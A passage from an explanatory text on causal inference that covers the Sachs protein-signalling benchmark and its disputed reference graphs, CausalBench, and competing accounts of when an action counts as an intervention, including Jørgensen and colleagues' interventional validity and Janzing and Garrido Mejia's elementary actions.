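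The statistician Paul Holland rejected causal questions about sex and race. His 1986 slogan, "no causation without manipulation", implies that a characteristic is not a cause if nobody could have assigned it differently. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists him among several writers who accept a variable as a cause of an outcome only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that outcome. Pearl, by contrast, considers sex a cause because other variables, such as hormone levels and height, respond to it.

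Unlike weight, sex is nearly randomised at conception. A child's sex depends on which sperm reaches the egg, and this is very nearly a coin flip that the parents' income and education do not influence. A comparison of boys and girls is therefore close to a randomised experiment. It measures the effect of everything that follows from being born a girl, including how other people treat girls, so a researcher interested only in hormones needs a different experiment. Race is not randomised in this way, because children get it from the same parents who give them their home, neighbourhood and inheritance.

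Researchers have nevertheless run randomised experiments that many people describe as measuring the effect of race. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 invented job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago, and assigned the names at random. Applications with names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, got about one reply for every ten sent, while those with names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal, got about one for every fifteen.

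The experiment randomised the names on applications from invented people, so it didn't change anyone's race. The names presumably changed what employers believed about the applicant's race, and may also have changed what they believed about social class, in which case the names are versions of a treatment too. The experiment is good evidence that employers discriminate. It can't show how race affects someone's schooling or wealth before they apply for a job, because assigning the names at random made the qualifications about equal, on average, for both sets of names.

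Holland could accept this study as an experiment on names, and Pearl could draw a graph in which the name affects the employer's belief and the belief affects the reply. They would disagree only about whether the applicant's own race belongs in a graph as a cause.

### What "most people agree" can supply

People have to decide which experiments a true causal graph must predict, and they can do so by agreement. The SELECT protocol specifies the drug, the dose and the schedule, and anyone who accepts it as the meaning of "randomising semaglutide" can check whether a graph predicts the results. Hernán has asked for a similar broad consensus on the relevant interventions before researchers speak of a causal effect. Only the people who use the graph need to have the same experiment in mind.

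But agreeing on a procedure doesn't make it an experiment on the variable in the graph. If most people decided that randomising weight means assigning diets, a graph that correctly predicted the results would be true of dieting. It could still be wrong about the effects of Redux and semaglutide, and calling the variable "weight" would make it harder to see why. Everyone already agrees on how to randomise semaglutide, but it is still unsettled whether giving it counts as an intervention on weight.

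People can also agree on how to randomise a variable because they share the same ignorance, as Londoners would have if asked about drinking water before they knew it could carry cholera. Sometimes agreement isn't necessary. If diet, surgery and drugs all had the same effect on knee pain for each kilogram lost, researchers who disagreed about how to randomise weight would still get the same results.

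A better requirement is to list the actions that count as changing the variable, then check that they all produce the same distribution of the outcomes in the graph. The list has to come first, because someone who accepts only the actions that confirm the graph can never find it wrong. For body weight and heart attacks, researchers would randomly assign people to different treatments that remove the same number of kilograms, then count the heart attacks in each group. If the counts differed, the graph would need a separate variable for each treatment, with its own arrow to heart attacks.

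## Protein signalling in immune cells: a reference graph taken from the literature

Experimenters mostly act on living cells by adding chemicals, and they often can't be sure which molecules a chemical changes. This makes it hard to list the actions that count as changing a variable. The problem also affects one of the most widely used data sets in causal discovery, which comes from an experiment on human immune cells. Researchers test algorithms on these data by comparing the results with a reference graph. That graph comes from published biology and the output of an earlier algorithm, whereas the light tunnel's graph came from a randomised trial of each arrow.

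### Eleven molecules, one cell at a time

A T cell is a white blood cell that responds to infections. Activating it starts a series of reactions. In many of them, one protein attaches a phosphate group to another, which changes what the second protein does. Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, measured 11 of the molecules involved: nine proteins and two fatty molecules, PIP2 and PIP3.

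The experimenters gave separate batches of cells different reagents. Fifteen minutes after stimulating the cells, they fixed the cells to stop the reactions. They marked the molecules with fluorescent antibodies, and a flow cytometer recorded how brightly each marker glowed in one cell at a time. Most batches yielded between 700 and 900 cells.

The main analysis used nine conditions. In two of them, the cells received only general activators. In the other seven, they received a reagent with a particular target:

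| Reagent | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Akt inhibitor | blocks Akt |
| G06976 | blocks PKC |
| PMA | activates PKC |
| U0126 | blocks Mek |
| β2cAMP | activates PKA |
| Psitectorigenin | reduces PIP2 |
| LY294002 | blocks PI3K, an unmeasured enzyme that makes PIP3 |

Sachs and colleagues sorted the readings into low, medium and high, then looked for DAGs that fitted the data well with few arrows. According to Ramsey and Andrews (2018), in *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, the search started from a random graph and added, removed or reversed one arrow at a time. Sachs and colleagues ran it 500 times and kept the 17 arrows that appeared in at least 85% of the results.

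The researchers expected 18 arrows based on the literature. The algorithm found 15, but drew one backwards, from Plcγ to PIP3. It missed the other three: PIP2 → PKC, Plcγ → PKC and PIP3 → Akt. It also drew two less well established arrows, PKC → PKA, which had been reported in rat heart cells, and Erk → Akt, which had been reported in colon cancer cells.

The reagents made a large difference. The algorithm found only ten links in data from 1,200 cells without any targeted reagent, and it couldn't determine the direction of any of them.

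Sachs and colleagues then tested their graph's prediction that changing Erk should affect Akt but not PKA, even though Erk and PKA are correlated. They used small interfering RNA to reduce the production of each of the two forms of Erk. Reducing Erk1 lowered phosphorylated Akt (p = 0.00009) and produced no clear change in PKA (p = 0.28). Reducing Erk2 left Akt unchanged. The flow cytometry data don't separate the two forms, so "Erk" is a summary variable like total cholesterol, and the effect of reducing it depends on which form the experimenter reduces.

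### Three versions of the answer key

Later researchers wanted real data with a known graph, and these data seemed to come with one. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) lists 15 later works that used them. In November 2026, *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) still called the graph a "known ground-truth DAG". But the 2005 article supports at least three versions:

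| Version | Arrows |
|---|---|
| What the algorithm found | 17 |
| What the literature led the researchers to expect | 18 |
| Both combined, with the backward arrow corrected | 20 |

Many papers, including *FoundCause*, use a graph with 17 arrows. The only such graph in the 2005 article is the output of its algorithm, which has one arrow backward. Anyone who copies that graph is therefore measuring agreement with an earlier algorithm. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) starts from the same graph, reverses the backward arrow and adds the three missing arrows. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deletes the arrow from PIP3 to Plcγ to avoid a loop. According to *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025), researchers also disagree about whether Plcγ, PIP2 and PIP3 influence the other molecules at all.

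Opinions of the graph differ just as much. *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) describes it as "consistently accepted by the community", while *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) reports a debate about its reliability and especially its completeness.

The usual score counts errors the same way as for the light tunnel, with a reversed arrow counting as one error. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) scored 12 algorithms against a reference graph with 17 arrows, and the best, DAGMA, made 12 errors. A graph with no arrows has only 17 errors, as *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, and just seven of the 12 algorithms did better than that.

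*Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) used the same number of cells but a reference graph with 20 arrows, and DAGMA made 21 errors, one more than an empty graph would. If the two reference graphs differ only by three extra arrows and one reversal, those differences explain at most four of the nine additional errors, and the rest must come from how the two teams prepared the data or ran the algorithm.

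A single doubtful arrow can also affect how researchers explain a result. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* tests how well a method predicts p38 when PKA is hidden and activated by a reagent. The paper explains its best result by arguing that PKC remains a reliable predictor because PKA doesn't influence it, as the arrow PKC → PKA implies. But this arrow is one of the two less established ones. Ramsey and Andrews's algorithm reverses it, and they would leave its direction open.

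### What the arrows rest on

To be a true causal graph, the 17-arrow version would have to predict the result of randomising any set of the 11 molecules. Thirteen of its arrows start at PKC, PKA, Mek or PIP3, each of which was targeted by a reagent. The other four start at Raf, Erk or Plcγ, which no reagent targeted. Of these four, only Erk → Akt had its own experiment. The algorithm inferred the direction of Raf → Mek from how that arrow fitted with the rest of the graph.

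The evidence for the arrows from PKA is weaker than it looks from the list of reagents. According to *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, the cells that received PMA or β2cAMP did not receive the general stimulation that all the others received, so they differ from the stimulated cells in two ways. For PKC, the researchers also added an inhibitor to stimulated cells, but β2cAMP is the only reagent for PKA, where six of the 17 arrows start.

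Some versions of the data lack even that reagent. *PACER* (2026) uses a version with 5,846 cells in six regimes. The batch sizes add up to exactly this number without the cells that received PMA or β2cAMP, so this version apparently contains no intervention on PKA.

When a reagent changes a molecule further along the pathway, this shows only that some path leads to that molecule. Sachs and colleagues classify ten of their arrows as indirect because unmeasured molecules probably carry the effect. For example, their antibody detects Raf with phosphate at one position, but PKC acts on Mek through Raf with phosphate at two other positions. Indirect arrows don't rule out a true causal graph, because its arrows may run through unmeasured variables.

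A hidden common cause would be a more serious problem. In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy find an arrow from Jnk to p38 that is absent from the literature, and suggest that hidden variables may explain it.

The 20-arrow key may also lack arrows that form feedback loops. Sachs and colleagues write that signalling pathways are "rich in feedback loops" and that loops are the most likely reason their algorithm, which considers only DAGs, missed three arrows. The key contains all three but is itself a DAG, so if loops did cause the algorithm to miss them, the key must lack other arrows that complete those loops.

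One candidate is an arrow from PIP2 to PIP3. Ramsey and Andrews note that the biologists' diagram links these two molecules in both directions, and adding the arrow would create the loop PIP3 → Plcγ → PIP2 → PIP3. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) acknowledges that the cells contain feedback but assumes a DAG to allow comparison with earlier work.

### What an inhibitor changes

The flow cytometer measures the amount of Mek that carries phosphate groups. The inhibitor U0126 stops Mek from acting on Erk but doesn't necessarily remove those groups, so it may change what Mek does without changing the measured amount. The usual model of an intervention doesn't describe such a change, because it replaces the rule that sets the target's value.

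Sachs and colleagues dealt with the problem by overwriting the cytometer's measurements. If a reagent inhibited a molecule, they recorded its level as "low", and if a reagent activated it, they recorded "high".

In *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, Mooij and Heskes (2013) model an inhibitor by keeping the measurements and changing the rules for the molecules that its target directly influences. For example, if Erk = 0.8 × Mek + noise, an inhibitor of Mek might reduce the 0.8 to 0.1 and leave the rule for Mek unchanged. For reagents that change the amount of a molecule, such as psitectorigenin, they use an ordinary intervention.

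Eaton and Murphy make no assumption about the reagents' targets. They add each reagent to the graph as an extra point, much like Dawid's regimes, and learn from the data where its arrows go. They recovered the intended target of five out of six reagents, but the reagents typically affected neighbouring molecules as well. Psitectorigenin, for example, seemed to act on Plcγ as well as PIP2. Eaton and Murphy call an intervention that affects several variables at once a "fat hand" intervention.

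The cells that received U0126 show why the choice matters. Their levels of Raf and Mek both differed from those in the comparison cells, and the two levels rose and fall together almost perfectly from cell to cell. These are the predictions for the average levels, given that Raf influences Mek:

| What U0126 does | Measured Mek | Measured Raf |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the level of Mek | changes | stays the same |
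| Blocks Mek's activity, without feedback | stays the same | stays the same |
| Blocks Mek's activity, and Mek also influences Raf | changes | changes |
| Acts on Raf as well | changes | changes |

The first row also predicts that Raf and Mek become independent, since setting Mek removes the arrow from Raf. The data rule out the first two rows but don't distinguish between the last two. Mooij and Heskes favour feedback, while accepting that the reagent may have other targets. Ramsey and Andrews cite a biochemical study in which Mek activates Raf, which supports feedback but doesn't exclude side effects. A second Mek inhibitor with a different chemical structure would help settle the question, because it would probably have different side effects.

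Papers also differ on what LY294002 targets. Mooij and Heskes assume that it changes the rules for both PIP2 and PIP3, whereas *Ancestral Causal Inference* (2016) treats PIP3 as its only main target.

### How the graph changes

Mooij and Heskes fitted their model to eight of the conditions, using the measured amounts instead of three coarse levels. Their best DAG resembles the literature less than the 2005 graph does. For example, it has an arrow from Mek to Raf, while the literature has one from Raf to Mek. When they allowed loops, they found evidence for two-way influence between Mek and PKC, between Mek and PKA, and between Akt and Erk.

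They also scored how well each graph fits the data, and a lower score is better. With nonlinear effects and normally distributed noise, the results in thousands were:

| Graph | Score |
|---|---|
| Literature | 87.8 |
| Sachs and colleagues | 81.8 |
| Mooij and Heskes, no loops | 77.7 |
| Mooij and Heskes, loops allowed | 76.6 |

Choosing different arrows improved the fit much more than allowing loops did. Mooij and Heskes selected their graphs by this score, so those graphs were bound to do well on it. They leave to future work whether the graphs would also predict new experiments better.

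Ramsey and Andrews's algorithm also allows loops. It found two-way influence between Raf and Mek and between PKA and Akt, and in three more pairs at a less strict setting. Only the loop between Akt and Erk appears on both teams' lists, and Ramsey and Andrews suspect that a hidden common cause may explain it. The evidence for feedback in these cells is therefore much stronger than the evidence for most of the individual loops.

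Their algorithm missed Mek → Erk, one of the best-known arrows in the literature, because the measured amounts of the two proteins are nearly unrelated. Mooij and Heskes also noticed this and, assuming the literature is right, regard it as a violation of faithfulness.

They also found that, in the published data, the first 848 Raf and Mek readings from cells that received the Akt inhibitor are identical to those from cells that received LY294002. At least one of the two sets must be wrong, so an algorithm that learns from both may draw false conclusions about what these reagents do.

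*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* compares a range of methods on the data. Methods that relied on the reagents' intended targets gave fairly consistent graphs, while those that had to learn the targets agreed less. The agreement among the first group may partly reflect their shared assumptions. The paper concludes that it is hard to say which method is best because the true graph is only partly known.

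### Silencing one gene at a time

Newer experiments have better-defined interventions. In CRISPR interference, a short guide molecule directs a protein to a chosen gene, and the protein reduces that gene's activity. Researchers add many different guides to a pool of cells, so chance largely determines which gene is targeted in each cell. They then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. They know which gene each guide targets, but not the causal graph.

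*CausalBench* (2022) uses data from such silencing experiments to score algorithms without a complete reference graph. According to *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration*, the data come from two human cell lines, and the benchmark also compares results with existing biological knowledge.

For each arrow A → B in a proposed graph, the benchmark compares the activity of gene B in cells with A silenced and in cells with no gene silenced. It measures the difference between the two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the values in one group would have to shift to match the other. The first score is the average distance over all the arrows, so a high score means the arrows correspond to strong effects.

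An algorithm could get a high average by proposing only a few very strong arrows. The second score, the false omission rate, guards against this by measuring the share of unconnected pairs in which silencing one gene does affect the other. A lower rate is better.

Neither score can distinguish direct from indirect effects. Suppose the correct graph is A → B → C, silencing A lowers both B and C by 2 units, and silencing B lowers C by 2 units. The average distance is then 2. Adding an arrow from A to C leaves the average at 2 and can't create an omission, so the wrong graph scores at least as well as the right one.

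The scores also don't test a graph's predictions about the size of the effects or about silencing several genes at once. But they don't require a DAG, and unlike most of the arrows in the immune-cell graph, they rest on experiments in the same kind of cells.

The main result of *CausalBench* was that methods with access to silencing data did no better than methods that used only observational data. Methods based on causal theory also did no better than others. This contradicts the results on simulated data and is surprising given how much the reagents helped in 2005. The algorithms may have used the interventions badly, so the result doesn't show that interventions are uninformative.

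Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, describe a contest to develop better methods. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* reports that methods developed for the benchmark outperformed the older, theory-based ones. It also notes that measurements of gene activity are noisy and that silencing may work better in some cells than in others, so a weak effect is easy to miss.

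More recently, *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* used an AI model to predict the results of silencing further genes in experiments that nobody has run. It added these predictions to the data before applying the best methods from the contest. This significantly lowered the false omission rate, so the predictions helped the methods find real effects they would otherwise have missed. The rate would fall whether those effects were direct or indirect, so some of them may be indirect.

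## Two modellers who cannot agree whether an intervention took place

Biologists who want to leave an arrow from Mek to Raf out of their graph can say that the Mek inhibitor acted on Raf directly. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that people can always defend a graph by redescribing the experiment this way, and that the standard theory of causal graphs has no rule for when they may do so. They introduce the problem with an invented conversation between two modellers, Omar and Sofia.

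### Omar's three attempts

Omar has measured two normally distributed quantities, A and B. Both have mean 0, their variances are 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but he doesn't know which causes the other. He can't tell from his measurements, because B = A + noise and A = 0.5 × B + noise fit them equally well.

Sofia is certain that A causes B, and suggests that Omar check by setting B to 5. If she is right, A will keep its mean of 0 and its variance of 1. If B caused A, the mean of A would rise to 2.5 and its variance would fall to 0.5. Omar tries three times. He never says what he did, only what he observed:

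| | A | B | Sofia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | mean 2, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 7 | B isn't 5, so try again |
| Attempt 2 | always 1 | always 5 | you intervened on A too |
| Attempt 3 | mean 0, variance 1 | always 5 | A causes B, as predicted |

Sofia would have rejected any attempt that changed A, so the test could only end in her favour. Someone who believed that B causes A could use the same method. They would reject attempt 3 on the grounds that Omar must have interfered with A's response to B, and wait for an attempt that gave A a mean of 2.5.

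The problem is that "set B to 5" is ambiguous. If it means doing anything that makes B always equal 5, attempt 2 refutes Sofia's prediction. If it means doing so without changing the distribution of A, her prediction is true by definition, even if B causes A. She needs a meaning that makes her prediction true if A causes B and false if B causes A.

### Actions, models and interpretations

Jørgensen and colleagues start with a set of actions, one of which is to do nothing. Each action leads to a probability distribution over the raw measurements. A *representation* is a list of variables calculated from these measurements, as total cholesterol is calculated from LDL and HDL. The model is a DAG over these variables and a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents. It must reproduce the distribution that results from doing nothing.

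The modeller also lists the interventions that the model is meant to cover. An *interpretation* then determines which of these each action counts as. An action may count as one intervention, several or none, and doing nothing never counts as an intervention.

A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if its predictions hold for every action that counts as an intervention. For example, an action that counts as setting B to 5 must produce the joint distribution that the model predicts for that intervention. A single failure refutes the model. An action that doesn't count as an intervention can't refute it, so every model is valid under an interpretation in which no action counts as one.

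A model is not valid just because some intervention in it reproduces what happened. In this framework, an intervention can replace a variable's rule with any other rule, including one that still depends on the variable's parents. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can therefore describe any action after the fact. If A causes B, we can say that in attempt 1 Omar gave A a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and made B equal 0.75 × (A − 2) plus noise. If B causes A, we can describe the same attempt by saying that he gave B a variance of 7 and made A equal 2 + 0.43 × B plus noise. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *emulation*, and it provides no evidence for either arrow.

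### An interpretation under which no model can fail

The obvious interpretation takes over the mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it meets three conditions:

1. Each of those variables now has the conditional distribution that the intervention specifies.
2. Every other variable has the same distribution given its parents as before.
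3. The new joint distribution has the Markov property with respect to the graph.

Suppose an action meets all three conditions. By condition 3, the joint distribution after the action is a product with one factor for each variable. The targeted variables have the new factors that the intervention specifies (condition 1), and the others keep their old factors (condition 2). The model's prediction is this same product, so it must be correct. Every model that fits the observational data is therefore interventionally valid, and no experiment can refute it.

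This can protect a wrong graph from refutation. A modeller might believe in the reversed graph for the clinic, in which the drug influences severity. That graph implies that p(severity | drug) should be the same in the trial as in the clinic. The trial seems to refute the modeller because this probability changes.

But the believer can reply that no other factor has changed, since the proportion of patients who got the drug was one half in both the clinic and the trial. By the three conditions, then, the researchers intervened on severity and not on the drug, even though they assigned the drug by coin flip and did nothing to change how ill anyone was. The reversed graph correctly predicts recovery rates of 70% and 50% for an intervention that makes half of each group severe cases.

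### Why better interpretations are hard to find

Jørgensen and colleagues list five properties that a good interpretation might have:

- **D0:** An action counts as an intervention on a variable only if it gives the variable the distribution that the intervention specifies.
- **D1:** If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
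- **D3:** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- **D4:** An action that creates a dependence which the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

D1 to D4 together lead back to the circular interpretation, though each sounds reasonable on its own. To see why, suppose that an action changes the distribution of the variables and counts as some intervention d.

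By D4, the new distribution has the Markov property, so it is a product of one factor for each variable. Let b be the intervention that gives every variable the factor it now has. The model's prediction for b then matches what happened. If b isn't on the list, we add it. By D1, the action counts as b, and by D3 it still counts as d, because a longer list makes no difference. By D2, the model must make the same prediction for d as for b. The prediction for d therefore also matches what happened, whatever the action was and whatever graph we started with.

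Attempt 2, for example, counts by D1 as the intervention that sets A to 1 and B to 5, because that intervention predicts the result perfectly. Sofia's model makes different predictions for this intervention and for setting only B to 5, so by D2 the attempt can't count as both. We therefore can't count it as setting only B to 5, which is the interpretation that would have refuted her graph.

D1 seems the most doubtful of the four, since it classifies an action entirely by its results. In the clinic example, D1 makes the trial count as an intervention on severity, though nobody who had watched the researchers flip coins to decide who got the drug would describe it that way.

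### Perfect interventions and single variables

One solution is to give up D1 and admit only *perfect* interventions, which make a variable independent of its parents, as a coin flip does. An action then counts as an intervention on exactly the variables it makes independent of their parents, plus any parentless variables whose distribution it changes. The other variables must still depend on their parents, but not necessarily in the same way as before. This criterion makes it possible to refute a model. For example, raising only LDL counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the graph with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease predicts the wrong result.

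Another way out is to give up D2 and let every action count as an intervention on each single variable whose rule it has changed, whatever else it has changed. Applied to Omar's three attempts, with all the relevant interventions on the list, the two interpretations give these verdicts:

| | Perfect only: A → B | Perfect only: B → A | Single variable: A → B | Single variable: B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
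| Attempt 1 | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Attempt 2 | not refuted | not refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Attempt 3 | not refuted | not refuted | not refuted | refuted |

Allowing only perfect interventions doesn't settle the dispute. After attempt 3, A is independent of B, so a believer in B → A has to count the attempt as an intervention on both variables, and that model correctly predicts the result. The reversed graph in the clinic example avoids refutation in the same way. To refute B → A under this interpretation, Omar would have to act on A instead. If A causes B, raising A by 1 also raises B by 1. A believer in B → A would count this as raising B by 1, which should raise A by only 0.5.

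The single-variable interpretation distinguishes the two arrows in attempt 3, but it is very strict. Under it, attempt 2 refutes both graphs, though that attempt may only show that Omar was clumsy. In general, if people can do anything that changes two variables' rules at once, some list of interventions makes the model invalid. For example, a hospital that admits sicker patients and gives them all the drug would refute even the correct graph for the clinic. This counts as giving everyone the drug, so the graph predicts that half the patients will be severe cases, but more than half would be.

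The verdict on a graph can also depend on how we describe an experiment, which is a poor reason to accept or reject the graph. If we describe the clinic's trial as one action that treats half the patients, p(drug) doesn't change and the reversed graph passes. If we describe it as two actions, treating everyone in one group and nobody in the other, both change p(drug) and the reversed graph fails.

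Strictness also limits what researchers can conclude from the experiments they have run. In another example, A and B have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. One action raises A by 1 and B by 0.5, and another makes B independent of A with a mean of 1. If each action changes the rule for only one variable, the arrow must run from A to B. Suppose, however, that an untried action raises both variables by 1. It counts as raising A by 1, and under the graph B should then rise by only 0.5. The graph is therefore right for the researchers' experiments but not interventionally valid for everything people can do.

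An unusual set of actions can even make the wrong arrow look right. Suppose lamp 1 is on half the time and influences lamp 2, which is on 60% of the time when lamp 1 is on and 40% when it is off. People can act only on both lamps together. One action keeps lamp 2 on and makes lamp 1 light up 60% of the time. Another keeps lamp 1 on and makes lamp 2 light up half the time. Two matching actions keep a lamp off instead. If each action counts as setting only the lamp it keeps on or off, lamp 2 seems to influence lamp 1, and the reversed graph predicts every result correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues describe these actions as fine-tuned to have this effect, and mention earlier suggestions that causal models should exclude such coincidences.

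Giving up D3 or D4 helps less. Without D3, a modeller may be able to avoid having a model refuted by lengthening the list of interventions. Suppose the graph contains two unconnected variables and the only available action sets both to 0. If the list contains only "set the first variable to 0", the action can count as that intervention and refute the model. Once "set both to 0" is added to the list, the action counts as the added intervention instead and no longer refutes the model.

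Without D4, experiments can refute only graphs with a missing arrow. For example, somebody could weight two coins so that each lands heads 70% of the time, and then glue them together. A graph with no arrow between them predicts two heads in 49% of tosses, but the glued coins land with two heads in 70%. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables rules out no dependences, so experiments cannot refute it.

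### The simplest action

The remaining proposal is to keep only the simplest of the actions that the single-variable interpretation would accept for an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues motivate it with a person who never exercises and wonders what smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week's holiday would do to their heart. Researchers could pay similar people to smoke a pack in a week, but participants who also took up hard exercise to compensate would spoil the study.

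Requiring everything except smoking to stay the same doesn't help, because smokers have to carry a lighter and take breaks, and their hearts must be free to change or there would be nothing to measure. The problem with the exercising participants seems to be that they did more than smoking required.

In Omar's case, this gives the answer Sofia wanted. Suppose he turned two knobs in attempt 2 and one knob in attempt 3, and the only intervention on the list is setting B to 5. Then only attempt 3 counts, A → B survives, and B → A is refuted.

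The idea resembles the philosopher David Lewis's theory of statements such as "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". Lewis considers the possible worlds most similar to ours in which kangaroos have no tails, and asks whether they topple over there. But he points out that making a world more like ours in one respect can make it less like ours in another. If the kangaroos' tracks in the sand look as they do now, something other than tails must have made the marks. Choosing the simplest action has the same kind of problem, because an action can be simple in one respect and complicated in another.

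Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks each of six positions equally often. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left, and 4, 5 and 6 are on the right. The reward is +1 at positions 1, 3 and 5, and −1 at the others. An observer who records only the side and the reward therefore sees a reward of +1 on two thirds of visits to the left and one third of visits to the right. The model has a single arrow from side to reward, and the interventions on its list are going left and going right.

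People can go left in many ways. Always going to position 1 is one of them, and it brings a reward of +1 every time, so the model is invalid under the single-variable interpretation. Under the simplest-action interpretation, it depends on what "simple" means. One measure of complexity is the inverse of the entropy, which is low when the person spreads their visits evenly and infinite when they always go to the same place. This may be sensible, because going to one exact position takes a more specific instruction than going left. Another measure is the number of steps, which is two for positions 2 and 5 and three for the others. Here are three ways of going left:

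| | Chance of +1 | Inverse entropy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1, 2 and 3 equally often | 67% | 0.91 | 2.67 |
| Always position 1 | 100% | infinite | 3 |
| Always position 2 | 0% | infinite | 2 |

If we measure complexity by inverse entropy, the simplest way of going left is to visit all three positions equally often. This gives the 67% that the model predicts, and the same calculation confirms its prediction for going right, so the model is valid. If we measure complexity by the number of steps, the simplest way of going left is always to choose position 2, which never brings +1, and the simplest way of going right is always to choose position 5, which brings +1 every time. The model is then invalid, and it is also wrong about which side is better.

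Inverse entropy works in this example because the person already visits the positions equally often. If they chose position 1 on 60% of their visits to the left and positions 2 and 3 on 20% each, the observer would see +1 on 80% of those visits. Spreading the visits evenly would still be the simplest action, but it would produce +1 only 67% of the time, so the model would fail.

The measure of complexity must also come from outside the model, because the number of variables' rules an action changes depends on the graph. Attempt 3 changes one rule if A causes B and two if B causes A, so each modeller could call their preferred attempt the simplest. Pearl has said that notions of similarity can be added to the do-operator "as an afterthought", because his theory is based on mechanisms instead. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that if we need simplicity to decide which actions count as interventions,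 it is basic to the theory.

### Starting from elementary actions

All these interpretations start from a graph and use it to determine which actions are interventions on its variables. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) instead starts from a set of *elementary actions* and defines the causal graph as one in which each of these actions changes only one factor of the factorisation. With two variables, X causes Y if some elementary actions change p(x) but not p(y | x), and the others change p(y | x) but not p(x).

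An earlier version of the paper, *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022), gives the example of a child who puts a ball on a sloping track. X is the starting position, and Y is the speed that two light barriers measure at the bottom. An older child may start the ball higher, which changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Moving the light barriers changes p(y | x) but not p(x). To change p(y) without changing p(x | y), somebody would have to replace the child and move the barriers in exactly matching ways. Position therefore causes speed.

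Everyone would have agreed about this without the definition. The definition matters more when it is unclear what an intervention would be, as with gross national product, which governments can influence through many policies. Janzing and Garrido Mejia compare such cases to a box with a row of knobs and a row of displays. Opening the box may show which knob belongs to which display, especially if the parts are far apart. But tracing a wire from a knob to a component is the same kind of task as tracing one between two components, so it can't be what makes causal questions meaningful.

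Under their definition, the direction of an arrow can depend on circumstances. In a hutch of rabbits, for example, one variable could be the total amount of food eaten in a day and the other the amount eaten per rabbit. The elementary actions are to change the number of rabbits, provide more or less food, and give the rabbits an appetiser.

Suppose there is plenty of food and ten rabbits eat 100 grams each. Adding two rabbits raises the total eaten from 1,000 to 1,200 grams and leaves the amount per rabbit unchanged. The appetiser raises both. Some actions change only the total and none changes only the amount per rabbit, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. Now suppose there are only 600 grams of food. Adding two rabbits reduces the amount per rabbit from 60 to 50 grams and leaves the total unchanged, while providing more food raises both, so here the total causes the amount per rabbit.

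Players have an urn of red and blue balls. Their elementary actions are to swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and to add or remove a red ball. Swapping changes both numbers, while adding or removing changes only the number of red balls, so the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If players could add and remove blue balls instead, the arrow would point the other way, although swapping would work exactly as before. So whether a swap counts as an intervention on blue or on red depends on what else the players can do. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this may be worrying, but they see no way to avoid it when the inner workings of a system don't determine the answer.

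They accept that causal relations therefore belong to the interface between a system and someone who acts on it, rather than to the system alone. They also prove two supporting results. First, if independent random devices control the elementary actions, the resulting distribution has the Markov property with respect to the graph. Second, if we drop some variables without creating a hidden common cause, an action that changed one factor of the old graph changes at most one factor of the new one.

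This helps Omar and Sofia because both must use the same set of elementary actions, whereas under the circular interpretation each modeller sorts the actions to suit their own graph. If they agree beforehand that turning a single knob is elementary, and attempt 3 consisted of turning a single knob, then B → A can't be the graph, because under that graph the action would have changed two factors.

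This definition resembles Jørgensen and colleagues' single-variable interpretation, as they note, but they think it demands too much because it requires at least one elementary action for each variable. In the clinic example, nobody can assign severity or change how patients respond to the drug. The graph would therefore be invalid by this definition, even though it correctly predicts what happens when doctors change whom they treat. Interventional validity allows such a graph.

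They also find a technical problem when X is always 0 until somebody sets it to 1. Nobody has then seen Y at both values of X under the same conditions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the action changed p(y | x). Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the results with the conditional probabilities stated in the model.

The larger gap is that the definition doesn't determine which actions are elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia say that this question lies outside their theory, but they think it can be studied scientifically, and point to quantum computing, where physicists count the basic physical operations needed for a task. Counting operations may help with molecules, but it is less obvious how to count them in a government's economic policy. Two economists with different counts could still draw arrows in opposite directions.

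### Defining causes by interventions

Philosophers have long discussed a related circularity. According to manipulability theories, C is a cause of E if manipulating C in the right way would change E. But manipulating C means causing it to change, so the definition seems to use the idea it is supposed to explain.

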